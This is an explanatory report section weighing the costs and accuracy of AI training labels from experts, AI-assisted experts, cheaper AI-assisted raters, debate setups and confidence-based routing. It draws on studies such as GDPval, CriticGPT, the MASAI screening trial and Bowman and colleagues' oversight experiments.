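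Hard items, like the borderline answers that split the physicians in Borgohain and Mariathas's study, also limit how much voting helps, even when experts share no false belief. Suppose experts are right 97.5% of the time on four-fifths of items and 60% of the time on the rest. They are still right 90% of the time on average, but a majority vote of three is right only 92.8% of the time, because most of the remaining mistakes are on the hard items, where each expert does little better than chance. A developer who wants better labels for those items may gain more by giving one expert more time, or finding a more specialized one, than by adding votes.

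### When no expert can judge the whole item

Some questions span so many specialties that no single person is qualified to answer them. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes handling these by asking each specialist only about their own field. For example, a cardiologist may not know what disease a patient has but can often say that it is not a heart disease.

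The method applies to multiple-choice questions with K options, each belonging to one field. For each question, the developer picks a field at random and asks its specialist whether the option from that field is correct. A "yes" gives the full answer, while a "no" rules out one option, which provides some information about the model's accuracy, A, even though nobody knows the right answer.

If the model is right, it never chooses an option that a specialist has correctly ruled out. If it is wrong, it has chosen one of the K−1 wrong options, and the specialist is equally likely to have ruled out any of them. The model therefore avoids the ruled-out option with probability (K−2)/(K−1). Let q be the share of questions on which it avoids that option. Then

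q = A + (1−A)(K−2)/(K−1), so A = (K−1)q − (K−2).

With four options, a model that avoids the ruled-out option 95% of the time has an accuracy of 3 × 0.95 − 2, or 85%.

A "no" contains less information than a full answer, so the developer needs more of them. Matching the precision of one ordinary label when estimating accuracy takes 1 + (K−2)/A "no" labels, where K is the number of options and A is the model's accuracy. For the model in this example, that is about 3.4, so the method saves money if ruling out an option costs less than about 30% as much as finding the right one. The method works badly when there are many options and the model is weak. Yin and colleagues also tested models on sorting Japanese financial reports into 16 industries, where accuracy was about 20% and one ordinary label was therefore worth about 70 "no" labels.

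The two kinds of label can also be used together. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options, 300 ordinary labels gave a standard error of about 2.4 points. Adding nine ruled-out options for each ordinary label reduced it to 1.8. Yin and colleagues also used ruled-out options to guide an automatic search for better ways of combining model calls, and the resulting systems beat several hand-designed ones.

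No specialists took part in these experiments. Yin and colleagues generated the labels from the answer keys, so every "no" was correct. Real specialists would make mistakes, and their fields would overlap. The formula also magnifies errors. If q is one point too low, the estimated accuracy is three points too low with four options and 15 points too low with 16.

Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not suit open-ended answers that are hard to turn into multiple-choice questions. The reply about the two medicines is one such answer. A cardiologist and a kidney specialist might each find nothing wrong in their own field, and the reply could still be wrong about how the drugs interact.

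## The case for experts working with AI

FrontierMath's reviewers found far more errors once they had AI help. Supporters of assisted review want more labelling to work that way, with a model doing part of the work and the expert still deciding on the label. The expert might then reach the same label sooner, or take just as long and miss fewer errors.

AI help can cover its cost by saving an expert a little time or slightly reducing errors. In the worked example, an expert costs $2 a minute and AI help costs $0.50 per item, so the help pays for itself if it saves 15 seconds per item. If it saves no time but cuts the expert's error rate from 4% to 3%, each extra correct label costs $50, compared with about $2,260 for adding two more experts instead.

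However, experts need time to read and check the AI's help. When it is wrong, they have to notice the error and then do the work anyway.

### What checking costs

Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much AI could save on the professional tasks in GDPval. In one scenario, an expert asks a model once to do the task, reviews the result and, if it isn't good enough, does the whole task from scratch. The expected cost is

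M + R + (1 − w) × H,

where M is the cost of running the model, R is the cost of the expert's review, and H is the cost of the expert doing the task alone. The model's win rate, w, is the share of tasks on which expert graders preferred its work to a human expert's. Ties seem to count as wins, because the 39.0% used for GPT-5 is almost the same as the 38.8% that CoinGeek's *Frontier AI models rival industry experts* reports for wins and draws together.

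The average task took an expert 404 minutes, or $361 at median wages, and the average review cost $86. Using the model saves money if M + R + (1 − w)H is less than H, which means that

w > (M + R)/H.

Running the model cost less than a dollar per task, so the break-even win rate is about 86/361, or 24%. Paying experts more would raise R and H together and leave this figure almost unchanged.

| Model | Win rate | Saving with no review | Expected cost with review | Saving with review |
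|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172-fold | $402 | 0.90-fold |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265-fold | $342 | 1.06-fold |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480-fold | $321 | 1.13-fold |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474-fold | $307 | 1.18-fold |

GPT-5 did a task for about 76 cents, 1/474 of the expert's cost. But the expert's review costs another $86, and the expert has to redo 61% of the tasks, which adds an average of $220. The total is $307 per task, so an expert working alone costs only 1.18 times as much. With GPT-4o, the expert reviews every task but avoids redoing only one in eight. This saves an average of $45 per task, so after paying for the review, using the model adds about $41 per task.

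Even if the model always won, an expert would still have to review its work, which costs $86 and takes 109 minutes. The saving therefore cannot exceed about 4.2-fold in cost or 3.7-fold in time.

Win rates have since risen a lot. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* listed win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the 2025 figures for H and R, and excluding the cost of running the model, the expected cost falls to $141, $157 and $204 respectively, savings of 2.6-fold, 2.3-fold and 1.8-fold. With GPT-5.5, the review accounts for $86 of the $141.

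OpenAI's later launch pages give no win rate that fits the formula. *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives only a relative rating (Elo) on GDPval-AA v2, Artificial Analysis's adaptation of the benchmark, and the results in *GPT-6 Astra* omit GDPval. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 44% of direct comparisons. Even a perfect win rate would raise the saving only from 2.6-fold to 4.2-fold, which limits how much the missing figures matter. Running costs are also unlikely to matter much, because at Astra's price of $50 per million tokens written, a model would have to write 1.7 million tokens on one task to cost as much as the review.

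### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the model's work as worthless whenever it loses to the human expert's, which underrates the model's work. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate GPT-5's losing work, they rated about half of it "acceptable but subpar" and about 29% "bad" or "catastrophic". In another 23% of cases, the new expert thought the model's version was better. If the expert had redone only the 29% rated bad or catastrophic, the expected cost would have been about $151 instead of $307, a 2.4-fold saving.

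However, the formula assumes that the reviewing expert notices every failure. The experts marked about 3% of GPT-5's failures, or nearly 2% of all tasks, as catastrophic, for example because GPT-5 gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. If reviewers missed one in ten of these and each missed failure cost $50,000, the average loss would be about $92 per task, more than the $54 that GPT-5 saves. The formula also leaves out the serious mistakes that experts make when working alone.

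The averages also cover very different tasks. Half of the tasks were worth $175 or less. If reviewing a $175 task still cost $86, the break-even win rate would be 49%. Small tasks are probably quicker to review, though, and the models did best on tasks that take people less than two hours.

In Patwardhan and colleagues' main scenario, the expert can ask the model for several attempts before giving up and doing the task alone. If there is no limit on attempts and each succeeds with probability w, this costs (M + R)/w, or about $222 per task with GPT-5, a 1.63-fold saving. They argue the real saving would be larger, because experts learn to write better prompts and review faster. But some tasks are much harder for a model than others. If GPT-5 succeeded 70% of the time on half the tasks and 8% of the time on the rest, its average would still be 39%, but retrying until it succeeded would cost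 about $604 per task. An expert who gives up after one attempt avoids the cost of repeated retries on the hard tasks.

The only way past the 4.2-fold limit is to make reviews cheaper or skip some of them. At an error price of λ, reviewing every task is worthwhile only if

λ > H + R/(1 − w).

This threshold is about $500 with GPT-5 and about $930 with GPT-5.5. A better model fails less often, so preventing each failure through review costs more. Having an expert check everything therefore becomes harder to justify as models improve, unless the remaining failures are unusually expensive.

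### From doing the task to judging it

GDPval's accounting covers producing work, such as a spreadsheet or a legal memo. A developer buying labels pays for something closer to the review, which the formula treats as a fixed cost. Checking time also sets a limit in labelling, but the 24% and 4.2-fold figures don't apply there, because reading a memo is much quicker than writing one, whereas an expert who checks a suggested label usually has to read the same material as one who starts without a suggestion.

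Let r be the time an expert spends reading an item, j the time spent deciding on the label, and t the time spent checking the AI's help. If the help spares the expert the deciding on a share a of the items, the average time is

r + t + (1 − a) × j,

compared with r + j without help. The help saves time if a > t/j. Say that the 20 minutes per label in the worked example consist of 12 minutes of reading and 8 of deciding, that checking the help takes 2 minutes, and that it works on 80% of items. The average label then takes 15.6 minutes and costs $31.70 with inference, compared with $40 unassisted. Perfect help would bring the cost down only to $28.50. In the news-sentiment budget described earlier, help that made choosing the label free would cut the cost of reading and choosing from €1.15 to €0.73.

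To save more time, the AI has to shorten the reading, for instance by pointing to the paragraph that contains the doubtful dose. But an expert who reads only that paragraph will miss errors elsewhere, so saving time this way may make the labels less accurate. The minutes here are invented, so timing experiments are needed to measure how much time pre-filled labels save in practice.

Expert grading in GDPval left room for a second opinion. Two experts agreed only 71% of the time, even though a comparison took over an hour. Patwardhan and colleagues also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time. They call it faster and cheaper than experts but not a full substitute for them, and they do not offer automated grades for every task.

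The five-point gap in agreement understates the difference in accuracy. Suppose each comparison has two possible answers, one of them right, and graders make mistakes independently. Two experts who are each right with probability p agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 71% agreement means each is right about 82% of the time. An automated grader that agrees with such an expert 66% of the time is right about 75% of the time.

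A grader with that record could still be useful to an expert. Under the same assumptions, the two would disagree on 34% of comparisons, and the expert would be wrong in disagreements that make up 13% of all comparisons. If a second look takes as long as the first, having the expert recheck only the disagreements would add about $29 to an $86 review. It could fix at most 13 of the expert's 18 percentage points of error. The actual gain would be smaller, because experts don't always change their minds when they should, and many GDPval comparisons depend partly on style and layout, where there may be no right answer.

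### Catching more bugs

A 2024 experiment tested whether AI help lets people find more errors. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to criticise code that ChatGPT had written. They compared it with contractors from the pool that labelled ChatGPT's training data. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They typically took about 50 minutes per critique, and could run the code and look things up.

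McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code so that they would know which errors were there to find. The contractors had to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers did not enforce this strictly. A second set of code contained errors that ChatGPT had made and earlier raters had spotted. People wrote critiques either alone or starting from an AI critic's draft, and raters scored the critiques without knowing where each came from.

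CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did alone, and raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On ChatGPT's own errors, raters preferred the model's critique 63% of the time. The planted bugs may favour CriticGPT because most of its training data was produced by the same procedure, while the set of ChatGPT's own errors favours people because it excludes every error that earlier raters missed.

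McAleese and colleagues thought the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews. The contractors also sometimes didn't know a particular software library, and some bugs were hard to find. If short reviews were the main problem, a developer might close part of the gap without AI by giving reviewers a checklist or paying them for longer reviews.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They mainly filtered the draft, deleting many comments and less often adding their own, because CriticGPT often flagged trivial problems or bugs that did not exist. Their critiques had fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than the critiques contractors wrote alone.

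These results measure the quality of critiques and do not show whether the help was worth its cost. CriticGPT made four comments per critique on average. If each took three minutes to check, they would add 12 minutes, about a quarter of the usual time, unless the contractor spent less time looking for bugs independently. Besides taking time to check, a false complaint does harm if the contractor believes it and marks correct code as wrong. McAleese and colleagues also did not train a new model on the assisted judgements, which would have been expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but warned that critics might introduce consistent biases of their own.

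The study's most useful result for label buyers may be its check of existing labels. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not about code. A contractor then reviewed each answer it flagged, using its critique, and in 24% of cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When second contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. At those rates, finding one bad label takes about four assisted reviews or about 17 unassisted ones.

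Some of that difference comes from selection, because the assisted reviewers saw only answers that the model had flagged. The difference is still a saving for a developer cleaning up old labels, but it doesn't show that the same person judges the same answer better with a critique. The contractors' verdicts were also the only evidence that the problems were real, and a persuasive critique could have influenced those verdicts.

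### A randomised trial in breast screening

The best evidence for assisted experts comes from medicine, where researchers can later check which judgements were wrong. MASAI, a trial in the Swedish breast-screening programme, randomly assigned about 106,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, the standard practice. In the other group, AI software first scored each mammogram for risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

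*Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the trial's publications and reports that the AI-supported group needed 44.2% less reading and had more cancers detected, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 in the control group. If the 44.2% refers to the number of readings, about 88% of the mammograms in the AI-supported group had only one reader, and that group needed about 174 readings for each cancer found, compared with 400 in the control group.

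Finding more cancers would be less impressive if the single readers had also missed more, so the trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening (or within two years of a woman's last one). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the difference could easily be chance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, which gives the totals as 82 and 93, therefore overstates the result by describing it as fewer missed cancers. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more in the interval cancer rate, and it did.

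Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The detection and interval rates explain the rise in sensitivity:

5.0/(5.0 + 1.76) = 74%, and 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55) = 81%.

Most of the rise comes from the extra cancers found at screening, 1.4 per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000. Many of the extra cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Sánchez points out that MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* is more optimistic, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. It also cites non-randomised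 studies in which AI support raised detection by 17% and 18%.

In MASAI, experts with AI did less work and caught more of a rare, serious problem. The trial also avoids the main objection to measuring errors with assisted raters, because interval cancers are discovered whatever the radiologists thought of the software's advice. At the worked example's prices, the same change in protocol would lower the cost of a label from $80 for two experts to about $45, including $0.50 for inference.

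That saving is available only to a developer who already pays for two experts per item. MASAI also changed both the number of readers and the information they saw, so we can't tell from it how much the marks on the images helped. Colonoscopy trials come closer to isolating this kind of help, because the software highlights possible growths while the doctor examines the patient. Sánchez describes a trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it.

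A trial that takes five years also tests software that is old by the time it ends. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one, so fewer of these cancers would have had only one reader. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers.

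Screening involves answering a narrow question about one kind of image. Judging a long medical answer is more like working out a diagnosis from a written case, and the evidence that AI assistance helps with such open-ended reasoning is much weaker. Sánchez found only one randomised trial of this kind. Physicians with access to GPT-4, now an old model, scored 76%, compared with 74% for physicians without it, a difference well within chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. For these cases, a buyer would have paid more for the assisted physicians than for the model and received worse answers.

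## The case for cheaper raters working with AI

If GPT-4 alone can outscore physicians who use it, a developer might ask why the person checking its answers has to be a physician. The argument for cheaper raters is that a good label takes both knowledge and judgement, and a model can now supply much of the knowledge. The rater still has to notice when an explanation contradicts itself or a quoted passage doesn't support the claim, but many people with no training in the subject can do that.

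The potential saving is large. A label that takes 20 minutes costs $6.67 from a rater at $20 an hour and $50 from a specialist at $150 an hour. For that $50, the cheaper rater could spend two and a half hours on the item, or seven such raters could spend 20 minutes each and vote on the label.

### What counts as matching an expert

Many studies show that AI help makes non-experts better, but this doesn't establish that they are as good as experts. A claim that they match experts needs a test that it could fail. Before collecting any labels, the developer should choose a margin, the largest increase in the error rate worth accepting. The experts and the assisted raters should then label the same items, and the reference labels should come from a source that the assisted raters could not influence. The assisted raters match the experts if the upper 95% confidence limit on the increase in their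 error rate is below the margin. The MASAI breast-screening trial used this kind of test to rule out a 20% rise in interval cancers.

Rearranging the break-even formula for the error price, λ, gives a sensible margin:

margin = (expert's cost − assisted rater's cost)/λ.

When a label takes 20 minutes, the cheaper rater saves about $43 per label. The developer can then accept an error rate up to 4.3 percentage points higher if a wrong label costs $1,000, or about 22 points higher if it costs $200.

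Passing the test takes a lot of items. Let D be the share of items on which exactly one of the two raters is right. If the two are in fact equally accurate, an 80% chance of passing takes about

n = 6.2 × D/margin²

items. Two raters who are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, have a D of 18%, so a margin of 4.3 points takes about 600 items. If they mostly make the same mistakes and D is 8%, about 260 are enough. Several of the best-known experiments used 100 items or fewer.

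### Four crowd workers for one expert

The idea that cheap labels can replace expert ones predates language models that can help with labeling. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate 100 news headlines. Ten workers rated each headline for six emotions and for how positive or negative it was overall. Six experts had already rated the same headlines, so they could measure how closely each rating followed the experts' average.

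An average expert's ratings had a correlation of 0.60 with those of the other experts, where 1 is perfect agreement. A single crowd worker's ratings reached 0.43, and the average of four workers' ratings reached 0.61. Matching one expert took two workers for anger, disgust and sadness, five for the overall tone, seven for joy and nine for surprise. For fear, even ten workers were not enough.

The crowd workers rated the same headlines as the experts and had no influence on the experts' ratings. But Snow and colleagues set no margin in advance, and they compared an average of several workers with a single expert. Averaging four experts would also have beaten one expert. The result is therefore stronger evidence about the price of labels than about the workers' skill.

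The price has changed too. Snow and colleagues paid $2 for 7,000 ratings, so a worker would have to make 70,000 ratings an hour to earn $20. If crowd workers earn $20 an hour, experts earn $150, and both work at the same speed, four crowd ratings cost 53% as much as one expert rating, a much smaller saving than the difference in wages suggests.

The crowd did well on some other language tasks. Workers read 177 passages containing the word "president" and chose whether it meant the head of a company, of the United States or of another country. Their majority vote differed from the reference label once, on a passage where the reference had wrongly classed an Egyptian president as a company head. On a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, a vote of ten workers was right 89.7% of the time. Experts had agreed with each other on 91% to 96% of such items.

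Snow and colleagues improved on simple voting by giving more weight to workers who did well on items with known answers. In the simplest version, a worker who is right with probability p gets a weight of log(p/(1−p)). Someone who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, someone who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, and someone who guesses gets 0. Their fuller version raised accuracy on the sentence task by an average of 4 points, although it needs some expert labels to set the weights.

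All of these tasks rely on ordinary English, which the workers already knew. People who know nothing about heart drugs cannot make up for the missing pharmacology by voting, but a model might help them with it.

### Questioning an unreliable assistant

In their 2022 experiment at Anthropic, Bowman and colleagues tested whether non-experts could get good answers out of a model that was often wrong. One group answered exam questions from MMLU, many of which need specialist knowledge. Another answered questions from a reading test called QuALITY, with five minutes for each question about a story of some 5,000 words that would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. The participants earned at least $20 an hour and could ask the model anything.

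| Accuracy | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people, each with model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either the model alone or people alone. They learned to trust its facts more than its long chains of reasoning or its arithmetic. Some asked about each possible answer in a fresh conversation to see whether the model contradicted itself. In the reading task, they asked for quotations they could look up in the story.

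However, they did not match experts. A single assisted person closed 55% of the gap between an unaided person and the expert estimate on the exam questions, and 63% on the reading task. The expert figures are weak benchmarks. The 90% is a guess at what a committee of experts would score on MMLU, and the 93.5% comes from people who had unlimited time to read. Neither figure is based on the 100 questions that the assisted participants answered.

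Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which a developer buying new labels could not offer them. Even when the four-person vote had the highest possible confidence, as it did on 84 exam questions, it was right only 81% of the time.

Bowman and colleagues excluded the best of the five participants in each group because the experiment needed people who knew less than the model. Working alone, these two scored 84% on the exam questions and 89% on the reading task, better than the combined votes of the other four people in each group, who had AI assistance. The researchers could not fully rule out cheating, but thought the two were unusually good at trivia and speed-reading. If so, a developer might gain more from finding talented generalists than from giving average ones an assistant.

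The reading task also shows that the saving can be small when expertise just means having read the material. At $20 an hour, five minutes costs $1.67, so four assisted raters cost up to $6.67. Someone who read the whole story would cost $5 to $10 at the same wage.

### Judging a debate

An assistant that is confidently wrong may mislead a rater who cannot check it. To reduce this risk, two advisers can argue for opposing answers in a debate, and the rater picks a winner. Supporters of this method hope that false claims are easier to expose than to defend.

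Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, using QuALITY stories that the judges could not read. The debaters could read the stories and show the judge short, verified quotations. The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Most of the human debaters came from New York University's debate team, and GPT-4 replaced them in a second version. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using a newer version of GPT-4 that they pushed to argue more persuasively.

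| Judges' accuracy | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human advisers | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | 88% | 78% |

Debate helped only when the debaters were good. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used and rarely answered its opponent's points. The human debates averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for the human consultancies.

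Consultancy is a weak baseline, since few developers would pay for an adviser that is wrong half the time. An ordinary assistant that tries to give the right answer would be a more useful comparison. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also compared debate with consultancy, using crowd workers who judged claims about COVID-19. Debate led to more accurate judgements both among people who accepted the scientific consensus and among people who doubted it.

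The judges in Khan and colleagues' study scored 88%, probably a few points below what people who had read the stories would have scored. Readers scored 89% in an earlier study, but on a wider set of questions. Khan and colleagues kept only the questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly, so they expected readers to score above 89% on them. Michael and colleagues estimate a ceiling of about 92.5% for a similarly selected set. The size of the gap is uncertain because the final test had only 47 questions.

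Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 judgements in over a thousand hours, an average of at least nine minutes each. At $20 an hour, each judgement costs about $3.10. Judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than judges who only read a finished transcript, so a developer can prepare debates in advance and show the same one to several raters.

The debaters may cost more than the judge. For each argument, a debater wrote 16 drafts and another model picked the most persuasive. With two debaters and three rounds, that makes 96 drafts of about 100 words each, based on a story of about 7,000 tokens. If the developer pays to process the story once per argument, a debate costs about one cent with a self-hosted model at $0.25 per million tokens and about $3 at GPT-5.2 Pro's prices. If the developer pays again for every draft, those costs rise to 17 cents and $16. These figures leave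 out the cost of hidden reasoning and of choosing between drafts.

It makes no sense to buy labels like these by hiring human debaters, because two debaters have to read the story so that one judge doesn't have to, and the judge is then less accurate than someone who read it. Michael and colleagues used human debaters only as stand-ins for more capable AI debaters.

### Emission figures from company reports

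Questions about stories are a convenient substitute for specialist work. Jacob Beck and several groups of colleagues instead studied a task that normally needs specialists, which is finding a company's greenhouse gas emissions in its reports. Raters must know, for example, whether a figure covers the whole company and which kinds of emissions it includes.

Beck, Steinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing data gaps in sustainability reporting*, had GPT-4 extract the figures from 139 reports. Seven non-experts learned the rules in two training sessions, and two of them independently checked and corrected each report. If they agreed on every figure and flagged nothing as unclear, as happened with 83 reports, their labels became final. The other 56 went to two pairs of experts, and all four experts met to settle the 28 reports on which the pairs disagreed.

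Beck (2025) concludes in his dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality*, that this approach can "substantially reduce reliance on domain experts". The experts did not have to review 60% of the reports. Whether this saved money depends on how many experts would otherwise have read each report. If every review takes the same time and wages are again $20 and $150 an hour, the process costs 53% less than sending every report to four experts, but 88% more than sending each one to a single expert. These figures leave out training and the final meetings.

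The study cannot show that the non-experts matched experts. No expert checked the 83 reports on which the non-experts agreed, so a mistake that both missed became part of the reference. Half of all the reports contained no valid emission figures, and agreement may have been easier on those. When experts did review a report, they chose one of the non-experts' values 97% of the time, but they could see those values and GPT-4's before deciding.

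A larger experiment on the same task is much less encouraging. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 crowd workers to check suggested figures for ten tables from the earlier dataset. The workers believed the suggestions came from an AI, but the researchers had written them so that they could control the errors. Workers spent about 55 seconds and earned about 20 pence per table. They got only about two-thirds of the seven scored tables right, whereas rejecting every suggestion would have given 57%. Offering a bonus to the most accurate workers made no meaningful difference.

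Accuracy depended heavily on the kind of mistake. Workers usually noticed a mistyped number or a figure from the wrong year, but not a figure that broke the reporting rules. The table shows how often they judged each kind of suggestion correctly, and how accurate a majority vote would be if they judged independently.

| Suggestion | One worker | Vote of three | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistyped or invented number | 82% | 91% | 96% |
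| Number from the wrong year or category | 77% | 87% | 92% |
| Number that breaks the reporting rules | 31% | 23% | 18% |
| Correct number that looks wrong to a non-expert | 21% | 11% | 7% |

Voting helps with mistakes that most raters notice, but it makes the labels worse on items that most of them get wrong. A developer who looked only at how often raters agreed would see labels that seem increasingly reliable on the items that need an expert. However, the workers had only a short tutorial, and the non-experts who built the original dataset might have done better because they had two training sessions.

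Beck, Kemeter and Dürrbeck (2025), in *Towards Integrating ChatGPT into Satellite Image Annotation Workflows*, report a saving of over 50% on satellite images with little loss of quality. The saving comes from a simulation in which people label only the images that the model labels with low confidence, so it supports routing uncertain images to people but is not evidence that non-experts can do the work with AI assistance.

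### Assessing answers about climate change

Judging a model's written answer is closer to what most AI developers pay for. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) asked people with a relevant education to rate short answers to questions about climate change. GPT-4 wrote a critique of each answer and quoted Wikipedia to support its objections on matters such as accuracy and completeness.

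The raters reported more problems when they had the critiques. To check whether such problems were real, the researchers wrote 30 examples that each contained a known fault. At least two of three raters found the fault in 77% of the examples with the critiques (about 23) and 60% without them (18). A difference of five examples could easily be due to chance. Because every example had a fault, the test could not measure how often the critiques persuaded raters to reject a good answer.

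Even if a gain of that size is real, raters would still miss nearly a quarter of the faults. Bulian and colleagues compared raters with and without help, so their result does not show whether climate scientists would have found more. When working without the critiques, raters who had used them in earlier studies found more problems than newcomers. Some of the benefit may therefore come from learning what to look for, which a developer could teach once instead of paying for a critique of every item.

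### Which cases matched experts

| Study | Item | Cheaper raters | Experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow and colleagues | Emotion in headlines, without AI | 0.61 (four raters) | 0.60 (one expert) | Equalled one expert on six of seven ratings, with no margin set |
| Bowman and colleagues | Exam questions | 78% | 90%, estimated | Narrowed the gap |
| Bowman and colleagues | Timed reading | 86% | 93.5%, estimated | Narrowed the gap |
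| Michael and colleagues | Unseen story, human debaters | 84% | 92.5%, estimated | Narrowed the gap |
| Khan and colleagues | Unseen story, AI debaters | 88% | Over 89%, estimated | Came close, but experts answered different items |
| *Addressing data gaps in sustainability reporting* | Emission figures, trained raters | Not measured | Not measured | Untested |
| *Bias in the Loop* | Emission figures, crowd workers | About 67% | Reference labels only | Far from the reference |
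| Bulian and colleagues | Faults in climate answers | 77% | No comparison | Possibly better than unaided raters |

None of the AI-assisted results passes the full test. Three in the table narrowed the gap with an estimated expert score, and the one that came closest used stories whose contents anyone could learn by reading. The only raters who matched experts worked without AI. They judged emotions in headlines and cost about half as much as an expert at today's assumed wages.

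Cheaper raters working with AI can be good value even if they are less accurate than experts. Suppose only a $150-an-hour specialist could read the stories in the study by Khan and colleagues, and each story took 22.5 minutes. A label would cost about $56 from the specialist and $6 from a judge with a $3 debate. If the specialist were right 92.5% of the time and the judge 88%, the judge's label would be better value unless a mistake cost more than about $1,100.

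The kinds of mistakes raters make matter as much as their average accuracy. Non-experts working with AI do best when they can check a claim directly against the evidence, such as a quotation from a story or a number in a table. A student judging the reply about the two medicines could confirm that a drug reference gives the same maximum dose, but might not realise that the patient's kidney disease makes that dose unsafe. Four more students would probably miss this too.

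## The case for letting the model label what it is sure of

The student who misses the patient's kidney disease may still judge most other replies correctly, and a model may need no help with the easiest ones. A developer can therefore choose the source of each label instead of using one protocol for the whole batch. Supporters of this approach, called routing, argue that it saves most of the cost of human labels because people review only the items where they are likely to improve on the model.

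### The routing rule

If each error costs λ, each item should go to the source with the lowest expected cost, c + λe, where c is the cost of the label and e is the chance that the source gets that particular item wrong. The average error rate over the batch can't be used for e because it doesn't show which items to send where.

With only a model and an expert to choose from, this becomes a threshold. Let p be the probability that the model's label is right, C the expert's price and e the expert's error rate. The model has to label every item before anyone can see how confident it is, so its own cost is the same either way. Keeping its label then costs λ(1 − p) in expected errors, and replacing it costs C + λe. The expert is worth paying if

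p < 1 − e − C/λ.

If the expert is never wrong, the condition is p < 1 − C/λ. Statisticians call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who studied when a machine that reads printed characters should reject a character instead of guessing what it is.

The expert in the worked example charges $40 and is wrong 4% of the time. The threshold is 88% if a wrong label costs $500 and 92% if it costs $1,000. If a wrong label costs less than about $42, the expert is never worth paying. The threshold stays below 96% however much a wrong label costs, because the expert is right 96% of the time and cannot improve on a model that is right more often.

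Adding the model as a third source of labels makes the choice less obvious. Suppose a wrong label costs $300, an assisted non-expert costs $6.75 and an expert costs $40. The error rates below are invented, and the totals leave out the few cents for the model.

| Kind of item | Share of batch | Error: model, assisted, expert | Total: model | Total: assisted | Total: expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
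| Clear | 70% | 1%, 2%, 1% | **$3.00** | $12.75 | $43.00 |
| Needs a reference book | 15% | 10%, 5%, 2% | $30.00 | **$21.75** | $46.00 |
| Needs a specialist | 10% | 30%, 20%, 5% | $90.00 | $66.75 | **$55.00** |
| Borderline | 5% | 45%, 43%, 40% | **$135.00** | $135.75 | $160.00 |

Choosing the cheapest source in each row costs $17.61 per label on average. Using a single source for every row costs $22.35 with the model, $25.65 with the assisted non-expert and $50.50 with the expert.

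The model labels the borderline items even though it is wrong on 45% of them, because the expert does hardly any better. Routing should depend on how much the next source would improve the label, which a low confidence score does not measure. A router based only on the model's confidence would send all of these items to the expert and waste money.

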